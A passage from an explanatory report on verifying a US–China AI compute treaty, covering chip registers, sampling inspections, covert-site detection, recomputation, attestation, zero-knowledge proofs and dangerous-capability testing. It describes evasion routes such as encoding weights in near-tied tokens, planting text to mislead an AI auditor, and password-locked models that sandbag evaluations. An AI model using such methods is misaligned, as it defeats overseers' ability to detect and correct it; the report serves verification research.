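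An electronic location check could then test the register every day. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

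The check is too coarse to tell neighbouring warehouses apart. It also fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in a decoy. This is a realistic worry, because Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke leading companies' hardware security. In May 2025 members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills that would require location checks on export-controlled chips, according to a Fudan University commentary. Two months later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, so Beijing may see an American location check as a way to spy on its data centres.

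### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips break the rule and inspectors choose n of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one offender is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips break the rule, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This holds whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, because the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that break the rule (f), not on the total. As a rule of thumb, inspectors need about 3 ÷ f checks for 95% confidence.

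But a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. The 12,900 B300s in the example would make up 1.3% of a register of one million chips, so inspectors would need about 230 checks. On a register of 10 million, they would need about 2,300.

"Breaking the rule" could mean that a chip has run a forbidden job, or just that it is missing. Suppose a government secretly moves 1% of its registered chips to a covert site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips by serial number, they will probably pick at least one that the government can't produce. The inspectors must choose the numbers themselves and give little notice, or the government could bring the missing chips back in time. The government could also claim that a missing chip had burned out, so the register should require owners to hand over its remains.

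Clerical errors make cheating harder to detect. If they affect half a percent of the entries on a register, inspectors who check 300 entries will find one or two chips missing even when nobody is cheating. If a government had diverted another 1% of its chips, they would find four or five missing. That difference could easily be chance, so inspectors would need a much larger sample before accusing anyone.

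Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that took part in a forbidden run without recording it. If a chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average, about one chip in 20 will save none in a month, which raises the number of checks needed from 300 to about 315. Shavit warned that a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to one run. Inspectors should therefore treat all the chips in a country as a single stock.

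On these assumptions, inspecting chips worldwide is feasible. Shavit estimated that it would take roughly 232,000 chip checks a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the checks would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. However, the American chips produced in 2026 alone would supply more than half the computing power that Shavit assumed for the whole world, so the number of inspectors would have to keep growing.

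Detecting a run thirty days after it ends may also be too late, because the developer could have copied the finished model abroad by then. Shavit proposes inspecting continuously and flagging runs when they reach a fraction of the limit, though this requires more checks.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Random checks cover only the chips on the register, so inspectors have to search for the others. Satellite images can help them find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that picks out data centres in these images. In tests it found all the data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. They acknowledge that this limit rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

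Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need big cooling towers or chillers, which are very unusual on a building that small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

A government willing to train more slowly could stay below the limit. At the power figures used above, a 10-megawatt site could run about 5,000 B300s, which would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly 230 days. The same site filled with H100s would take 405 days. Satellite monitoring therefore can't rule out a forbidden run of this size, but a government trying to avoid detection would need about eight months to complete it instead of three.

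Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night while most businesses do not. But many cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses also draw steady power, and US officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the US alone. Inspectors would also need the utilities' records, which the suspected government controls, and a covert site could generate its own power.

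Sales records can reveal chips that cameras would miss. Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch had located just 15% of the chips, although it searched only for large sites.

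Investigators can also estimate how many chips a country has from what its AI companies do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two approaches, one that counts every chip China has obtained by any means and another that estimates how many chips its companies need to train and run their models. If the second estimate were much larger than the declared stock, the declaration would probably omit some chips. The second approach would miss a secret project that served no customers.

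Some researchers have worried that data centres could be hidden on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal them, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone can build them at the scale frontier training requires. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have experience building them, so any company a government hired to build one secretly would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence.

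### People who might talk

Staff are probably the greatest danger to a large secret project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. The formula for inspections can also be used to estimate this risk roughly. If 300 people know about a project and each has an independent 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so reaches 50% after about 12 weeks and 95% after a year.

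With only 20 people, each with a 1% chance per year of exposing the programme, the chance of exposure within a year falls to 18%, and the cumulative chance takes about three and a half years to reach 50%. The 1% figure is invented, and a state that vets and monitors its staff could make it much lower. Automation also makes small teams more realistic, so a future covert programme might need few researchers, though it would still need builders and electricians.

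### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Current export controls show how hard it is to track chips once they have left the factory. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

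Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Huang said Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips but had found no proof. The Justice Department is also investigating. The case shows that leaving checks to the seller is a weak approach, because the seller has few options when a customer refuses. Under a treaty, a refusal could itself count as a breach.

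Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. If that many H100s were in one place, they would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days.

Most of these chips probably do ordinary commercial work, and nobody has suggested that they belong to a single secret project. But the range of estimates is so wide that if China joined a register and declared 500,000 smuggled chips, the US could not tell whether that was all of them or less than a third. China would also be admitting that its companies had evaded American law, so the US would probably have to promise not to punish the owners of declared chips.

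A register that begins at TSMC won't include chips made in China, so foreign inspectors would have to count those at the factories. Chinese-made chips are slower than American ones and there are far fewer of them, but the count would still have to be accurate. At the upper estimate of Huawei's production for 2026, hiding a tenth of the output would conceal the equivalent of 16,000 B300s, enough for the run in the example. Secret factories are less of a worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory able to make frontier chips is too big and complex to build in secret, and will be for the next few years.

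### Runs that are scattered, more efficient or begin with a finished model

Counting chips and finding large training runs both become harder if a developer can split a run between small sites. The chips in a training run normally exchange updates constantly, so developers pack them together. DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train on its own for a while before the sites combine their results. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a newer version that, in tests on models with billions of weights, produced models of similar quality to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

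According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips. The post also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could hardly use that many devices in secret.

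Hiding would be easier for a state with AI chips. It could split the 32,000 H100s from the example among 320 shipping containers, and a satellite could not distinguish the containers from other equipment. But splitting up the chips would not help the state obtain them. If the chips are on a register, 32,000 would be missing from their declared places however many sites the state used. It would also need to involve more people and set up fast connections between the sites.

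Better algorithms are a more lasting problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. Suppose the compute needed to reach a certain ability falls by a factor of three each year. A training run that needed 32,000 H100s and 45 megawatts would need about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts two years later, half the power of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. By then, an agreement that kept its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models well beyond what its negotiators intended, and lowering the limit would require inspectors to find smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a particular ability from spreading, but they think verification can delay its spread near the frontier, which gives countries time to prepare defences.

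A limit on initial training also misses work that developers do afterwards. To improve a trained model at mathematics, for example, a developer can have it attempt many problems, grade the answers and adjust the weights to favour the methods that worked. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which separate sites can do with much less communication than ordinary training needs. A covert programme could skip the largest run by starting from an open-weight or stolen model. Improving that model with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3,200 H100s and 4.5 megawatts for 90 days. Scher and colleagues set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, but 32 H100s could reach it in about 90 days.

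This also affects which chips belong on the register. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* says the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, runs models about 20% faster than the H100, although its peak operations per second are far lower. A register that included only chips above a certain peak speed might leave out some of the best chips for producing attempts.

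### How large a secret programme could be

Published estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They treat the roughly one million chips without a known owner as an approximate upper bound.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about finding the chips. Its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the US and China agree to control AI development together and audit each other's chip makers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group estimates the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and many of the others can be traced through customer records. *Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects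 a "current best guess" and lists it among the subjects that need more research.

Even counting 98.5% of chips would leave many uncounted. The table shows how long each number of H100s would take to complete 10²⁶ FLOP if one government controlled all of them and could use them together.

| Hidden chips | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A site at the limit of satellite detection | 10,000 | 290 |
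| The largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1.5% of 20.2 million chips | 300,000 | 10 |
| All chips without a known owner | 1 million | 3 |

The last two rows are extreme cases, because the chips that investigators fail to find would be spread among many owners in many countries. But a government would need only a small part of them to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. At current chip numbers, that limit looks too low for anyone to be confident that no state is secretly exceeding it. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be ten times easier to verify. A state that wanted to exceed it within three months would need hundreds of megawatts of power, which is hard to conceal.

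There is no good estimate of how soon inspectors would find a covert programme. Satellites might well spot the construction of a 100-megawatt site before the first chip arrived. A programme that diverted registered chips would face a high risk of being caught at the next round of random checks. The hardest programme to find would be a small site with loyal staff and chips that were never registered. It might go undetected for years, and inspectors would most likely find it through a tip from an insider.

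The start date of a register therefore matters a great deal, because investigators have to trace every chip sold before it. If they never found 1.5% of the American chips made in 2026, every 45 days of production would add enough untraced B300s for another training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

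## Checking what declared computers are doing

Inspectors who have counted every chip at a declared site still don't know whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. They could find out by logging in to the servers, but that would expose the weights, the training data and everything customers had typed. The inspectors therefore have to test the host's account of the work without reading the work themselves. (The host is whoever runs the site, usually a company with its government behind it.)

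Much of the research concerns recomputation, in which a computer repeats a small, randomly chosen part of the recorded work to check whether the record is accurate.

### Repeating a random sample

For a training run, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings that it used between one save and the next. Each interval is a segment.
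2. The developer puts each segment's record through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
3. The inspector receives the hashes and, some time later, picks segments at random.
4. The developer loads the records of those segments into a computer that both sides trust. The computer hashes them again, which exposes any changes since step 2.
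5. The computer starts from the weights at the beginning of each segment, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the weights that the developer saved at the end.
6. The inspector learns which segments passed, and nothing else.

Hashing stops the developer from rewriting a record after the inspector has chosen it. But the developer could still have falsified the record when creating it, so the computer has to repeat the work to check it.

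If the computer checks 1% of the segments, it will almost certainly miss a single false one. The formula used for checking chips gives the inspector a 63% chance of catching at least one false segment if 100 are false, and a chance of over 99% if 500 are.

Large violations leave many false records. Suppose a host must file one record per chip per day, and hides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP behind false records of ordinary customer service. On the B300s of the earlier example, the run would take 1.16 million chip-days and so require 1.16 million false records. Checking a random one in every 390,000 records would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this kind of bookkeeping "compute accounting", in which the host shows what most of its chips were doing, so that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A host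 that misused an approved model for one afternoon would leave far fewer false records and would probably escape detection.

### From proof-of-learning to exact replay

Researchers proposed an early version, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. It was meant to settle who owned a model, on the theory that only the real developer would have the intermediate weights. Shavit explains that checking a training run by repeating all of it is impractical because it would take as much computing as the original. Someone cheating might also be able to construct a second, false training history that ends in exactly the same weights.

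*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed the idea into a "proof-of-training-data" that makes a false training history harder to fabricate. The developer commits in advance to the seed, a number that determines all the random choices in training. A second test uses the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on data it has just trained on. If the developer says that a batch of data was used just before a save, the saved weights should do unusually well on that batch. These tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning published at the time, but a government with a reason to cheat would look for unpublished ones.

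The starting weights in step 5 matter because training has no single correct result. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two runs that correctly follow the same procedure from different random starting numbers produce different, equally valid models. Only short stretches of training from a recorded starting point can be reproduced, and even then rounding may cause slight differences.

The rounding problem comes from the order in which a chip adds numbers. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such sums in parallel, and the order can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once.

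Developers can fix the order in advance. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for others. Its replay matched the original bit for bit in all 2,100 training steps tested. In the two models compared with ordinary training, accuracy differed by no more than 0.011 percentage points. The models tested had 7 to 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is 200 times as large as the largest of them.

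Slowdown is a bigger worry in large training runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed so that an auditor can repeat every operation. Recording the hashes slowed training by 5% on one server and 22% on six. On six servers, combining their updates in a fixed order also took three and a half times as long as the usual method. If the slowdown kept growing across thousands of servers, no frontier developer would accept it. It might not, since few engineers have had a reason to work on the problem until now.

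### Checking models in use

A treaty might allow a host to run approved models but no others. To check this, the inspector's side has to recompute some of the answers that the host's computers gave to customers.

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each position, the computer scores every possible token and picks one at random, favouring high scores. The pick depends on a seed, so a checker with the same weights and seed should nearly always get the same token. Checking is faster than generating the text, because the checker already has the finished text and can process all of it at once.

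*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Its method measures how close each mismatch was. Harmless rounding changes a token only when the leading candidates are nearly tied, while a different model or different settings produce larger gaps, which add up over many tokens. The researchers tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts, producing about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. Five set-ups ran as declared, on different chips and software, and four had a deliberate fault. Detection was measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

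| Fault | Tokens needed, two 8-billion models | 30-billion model, checker on different chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Working memory stored less precisely | 1,000 to 5,000 | Detected reliably |
| Slightly more randomness in picking tokens | At most a few thousand | Not detected reliably |

When the checker used the same chips and software as the host, the method detected all four faults on all three models within a few thousand tokens. A host can also save compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. With these fingerprints, the checker needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version.

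The faults in the test are ones a company might introduce to save money. A government cheating on a treaty would more likely run a different model, which should be easier to detect. The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. At 1%, an inspector who ran 1,000 checks a day on an honest host would get ten false alarms a day, so an alarm could only justify testing more tokens.

Exact recomputation would remove most of that ambiguity. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) of MIRI argues that chips only appear to behave randomly. Cankaya ran popular models on rented Nvidia chips and got identical results whenever the chip type, software, settings and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The only exception was some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors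 that predicted the results of four types of Nvidia chip to the last bit, so the checker doesn't need the same chips as the host. The host would have to log one extra number each time the model runs, the number of requests in the batch.

This makes rounding errors usable as evidence, since a host that lied about its chips or processed unreported requests would produce different errors. But Cankaya's full test covered only one small model of 4 billion weights, and the program was not built for speed. A simpler approach is for the host to use software that gives the same results whatever the batch size. One such version reduced a chip's output by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version it built for V4.

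Once a computer has repeated a piece of work, it can easily check whether the work was training and whether the model was on an approved list. Deciding whether a customer's request broke a rule is much harder. Researchers have proposed using another AI model for this, which would read the records inside the sealed environment and return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That model could misjudge a request, and the host could plant text in the records to mislead it.

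### Work that never enters the record

Recomputation can prove that a host's records are true but not that they are complete. A host could file accurate records for 90% of its chips and claim that the rest were idle. Researchers have proposed several ways to check for missing records, or to avoid relying on the host's records at all.

| Method | What it can establish | What the inspector sees | How a host might cheat | State in late 2026 |
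|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording network traffic | Whether data leaving the site came from declared work | Hashes | Hide messages in answers; get data out another way | First pilot |
| Measuring electricity | Whether the power drawn fits the declared work | Power readings | Disguise the load | Laboratory tests |
| Limiting links between chips | That the chips can't easily train one big model together | Cables and settings | Rewire; train with less communication | Proposed |
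| Secure hardware | Which software a genuine chip started | A signed report | Attack the chip physically | On sale, but not ready for treaties |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | That a chip kept to a set rule | Signed claims | Break into the enclosure | Designs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated computation gave a stated result | Little beyond the claim itself | Leave other work undeclared | Works on modest models; slow |

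**Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would sit on the cables between a cluster and the outside world. It would hash everything that passes and send the inspector only the hashes. The host keeps the data and must later present whichever parts the inspector picks at random. The host fails the check if it can't show that declared work generated those parts.

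A host could still send out secrets inside ordinary answers. Wherever rounding leaves two tokens almost tied, the checker has to accept either, so the host can use its choice to encode a hidden file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes checks that cut this hidden capacity by more than 99%, to about 0.1 bits per token, with one false alarm in 10,000. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could still leak 40 megabits a second. Sending out K3's weights would then take a little over three days, compared with 19 minutes over an open connection. Exact recomputation would reduce the leak towards zero because the checker would no longer have to accept either token in a near-tie.

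The device monitors network traffic leaving the site, not the chips. A host could train a forbidden model and use it inside the same building, sending out only short conclusions. It could also get data out by radio, through the power cables or on a drive in somebody's pocket. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, Cankaya therefore proposes cameras, sensors and possibly guards around the site.

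The same paper suggests a check on idle memory. The inspector's equipment fills the memory of a group of chips with random data, then measures how long they take to return pieces of it. A chip that has secretly kept something else in its memory must fetch the missing pieces from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about 0.1. Filling the chips' fast memory would interrupt their work for tens of minutes. Cankaya knows of nobody who has shown that this timing works across a data centre's network.

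**Electricity.** During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange updates, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for this cycle, which repeats roughly once a second, in the power that a whole site draws. Other studies measure single chips. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), one earlier study distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on types of model that its classifier had not been trained on, and another reached 98%.

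Power meters are cheap and don't reveal the weights, so this is one of the easier methods to accept. But a host that knows which patterns the inspector is looking for can try to smooth out the rhythm in its power use. If the inspector compares readings with a reference recording, the host could also run forbidden training during that recording, so that later forbidden training looks normal. Power readings are probably most useful for deciding which records to recompute.

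**Links between chips.** Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to limit this exchange. Manufacturers could sell chips in fixed groups, or pods, with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside, or they could build in an adjustable cap on how many chips can be connected or how fast the connections are. A pod of 300 B300s, cut off from all other chips, would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could still run models that answer customers' questions normally.

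The inspector would mostly have to look at cables and would learn almost nothing about the host's business. But the same pod would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in 39 days. Methods like DiLoCo are also reducing the communication that training needs, so a cap that is safe today might not be in two years.

### Chips that vouch for themselves

Nvidia's H100 and its successors already have a confidential mode that encrypts what the chip is processing, so that even the building's owner can't read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed report of the software loaded at startup. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote inspector can confirm that the report came from a genuine chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection now extends across several linked chips, which large models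 need.

An attestation report identifies the program a chip started, so a general training program would produce the same report whatever data the owner fed into it. Proving more would require the program to keep its own records. Attestation is better suited to models in use, where an inspector could confirm that a particular answer came from a particular approved model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has documented offering this to customers, even though the chips support it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says secure hardware still needs research and development before governments could rely on it.

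The main reason is that a treaty inspector has to worry about the chip's owner, whereas a cloud customer worries about hackers or a dishonest employee. The owner may be a government with first-rate laboratories, unlimited access to the chip and plenty of identical ones to practise on. Cankaya thinks complete protection against such an owner is unlikely in the near future. An owner that extracted the signing key could sign any false report as if it came from the chip.

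Each government would also have to trust the other's manufacturers. Beijing has already summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one chip, and Washington would be very unlikely to accept a report signed by Huawei. Inspecting the chips wouldn't remove the need for trust, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

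*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors the chip and signs statements about its work. This device, called a flexHEG, could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip from joining a training run above an agreed size. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

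The fuses would make both cheating and accidents expensive, and a government might suspect that its rival could trigger them remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes extra parts that can be built into new chips or fitted to existing ones. New chips take years to develop, and the old ones would still be running in the meantime.

### Proofs that need no trusted computer

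A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that lets a host convince an inspector that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the weights or data used. The inspector doesn't need a trusted chip or access to the building. If these proofs took little enough computation to produce, they would be the best solution to the secrecy problem, although they cover only the work that the host declares.

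Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, while the inspector needed just over two seconds to check the proof. For a model with 13 billion weights, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run on 2,048 tokens.

Proofs of training are getting faster to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for producing them, took 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion weights, though for only 512 tokens. The time rose only eightfold when the model grew a hundredfold. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) predicts that specialized hardware will help further, and reports that memory is the first limit chips reach.

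The amount of computation currently needed depends on what has to be proved. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days and, like others in the field, conclude that this is impractical. That figure assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes instead that one proof covers the whole finished answer, and that the inspector wants proofs of only a few answers. On those assumptions, a fleet of 200,000 chips could set aside 100 to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of those proofs revealed a violation, the inspector could be 95% sure that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, if the computation needed keeps growing as slowly as it has in tests.

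The fleet handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a margin of 0.028% amounts to nearly five million requests. That would be acceptable to an inspector looking for a large hidden training run, but not to one trying to detect whether someone is getting help with a biological weapon. Recomputation has the same weakness whenever it relies on samples.

Another problem is that these proofs work with whole numbers, so the proven result differs slightly from what the chip produced, and somebody has to decide whether the difference is a sign of cheating. Nobody yet knows how to prove the chip's exact rounding. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* avoids most of the computation and takes milliseconds, but it shows the inspector a small part of the weights and of the model's internal calculations. A developer might allow this once, but thousands of checks would reveal a good deal of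 its model.

### A computer that both sides trust

Until such proofs take much less computing power, recomputation needs a computer that handles the host's weights and data in readable form. The host will fear that a computer supplied by the inspector leaks them, and the inspector will fear that one supplied by the host always returns "pass". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

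Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with radiation counters, which are far simpler than a computer able to run a frontier model. American engineers built systems such as TRIS and CIVET to let inspectors confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. These systems analyse the object's radiation inside a closed device and show the inspector only a yes or a no. After three decades of such work, nobody has built electronics of any complexity that both sides trust. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

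Cankaya proposes a checking facility that does not require both sides to trust the same computer. It would contain at least three small clusters from different supply chains, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three would receive the same records and repeat the same work. Nothing would leave the room unless their answers agreed, and both sides would see whatever left. Both sides would still have to trust some simple parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, but either could examine these under a microscope.

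The fast AI chips inside each cluster don't have to be trustworthy either. A small, simple controller gives them the inputs but not the result the host claimed. Without that result, a sabotaged chip can match it only by doing the calculation correctly.

The inspector's cluster could still leak a little information by disagreeing on purpose, since each blocked answer conveys one bit. The two sides would therefore agree on how many faults to tolerate. A genuine disagreement would be more awkward to handle. It might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray particle hitting a memory chip, and Cankaya leaves open how the two governments would decide which. They would need to agree on the procedure beforehand, with each step of the investigation revealing somewhat more than the last.

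Cankaya's blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version of this design, with separate devices fitted to existing data centres and a checking cluster that can release very little information. These researchers already want verification to work, and MIRI in particular wants a treaty that would be impossible without it.

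### Could Britain be the third party?

China would probably not accept a British-run checking centre that received Chinese weights, because Britain is a US ally, but Cankaya's design requires less trust in Britain. The equipment would stay inside the host's own building, so no weights would go to Britain, and the host would monitor everything that came out. Britain would supply one of the three clusters, and China's secrets would be safe even if Britain shared everything it knew with the US. China's remaining worry would be that Britain and the US might rig their clusters to report a false violation. The Chinese cluster would then give a different result and block the report, though the mismatch would still look bad for China.

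China could ask for a different third party at its own sites, and the US might do the same, since there is no obvious reason for one country to serve everywhere. Small countries would struggle in this role because few have an independent supply of suitable chips. Britain, too, would have to buy most of its AI chips from American companies and could contribute only the simpler controllers.

Britain has made no publicly known offer to host or supply such equipment. Its research agency ARIA commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study, and a blog post by tomsmilton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, urges Britain to do more. For now, its most realistic role is probably to host tests. American and Chinese engineers could attack the same prototype at a British laboratory, using an open-weight model so that neither side would put any secrets at risk. If both teams failed to break it, each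 government would learn this from its own engineers.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published together on 24 November, considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, and reports that the methods vary in maturity. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. AISI would have a natural role in that joint work, but China's counterpart would also have to take part, and the existing network of institutes does not include it.

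### How long and how much

Published estimates of when these checks could be ready are rough and mostly come from people building the systems. The scheme that Harack and colleagues thought could be ready within a few years needs two things that don't exist yet: special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, for the confidential checks.

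*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Equipping real data centres would cost much more. Cankaya's goal is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install, but nobody has yet shown that this is achievable. For scale, 1% of the $650 billion that five American companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 would be $6.5 billion.

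Two companies describe their work in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot that combines network recording with the DiFR method on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes what it finds, including failures. A rack probably holds a few dozen chips, while the clusters a treaty would have to cover hold 100,000 or more.

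## Checking model behaviour, incident reports and military use

Monitoring equipment can confirm that a data centre ran an approved model on the chips its owner declared, but it can't show how the model will behave, whether a government has failed to report an accident, or whether an officer or a program will choose military targets. Most US, Chinese and British commitments concern conduct of this kind. Verifying them requires evidence from tests, written records and people, any of which a government could tamper with more easily than it could hide 30,000 chips.

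### Testing for dangerous abilities

By the end of 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

Testers measuring a model's abilities give it every advantage, because they want to know what it could do for someone who had stolen it or removed its safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters switched off and, at that time, access to the open internet. In a cyber test, testers put the model in a simulated company network, ask it to fetch a protected file, and repeat the exercise many times. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have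 completed AISI's hardest such test, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

A success like that is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but a failure is only weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have allowed too little time or the model may be holding back. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a little further training usually brought it out again. That training requires the weights or the developer's help, so a foreign inspector who could only send questions over the internet might miss an ability that a government had deliberately hidden.

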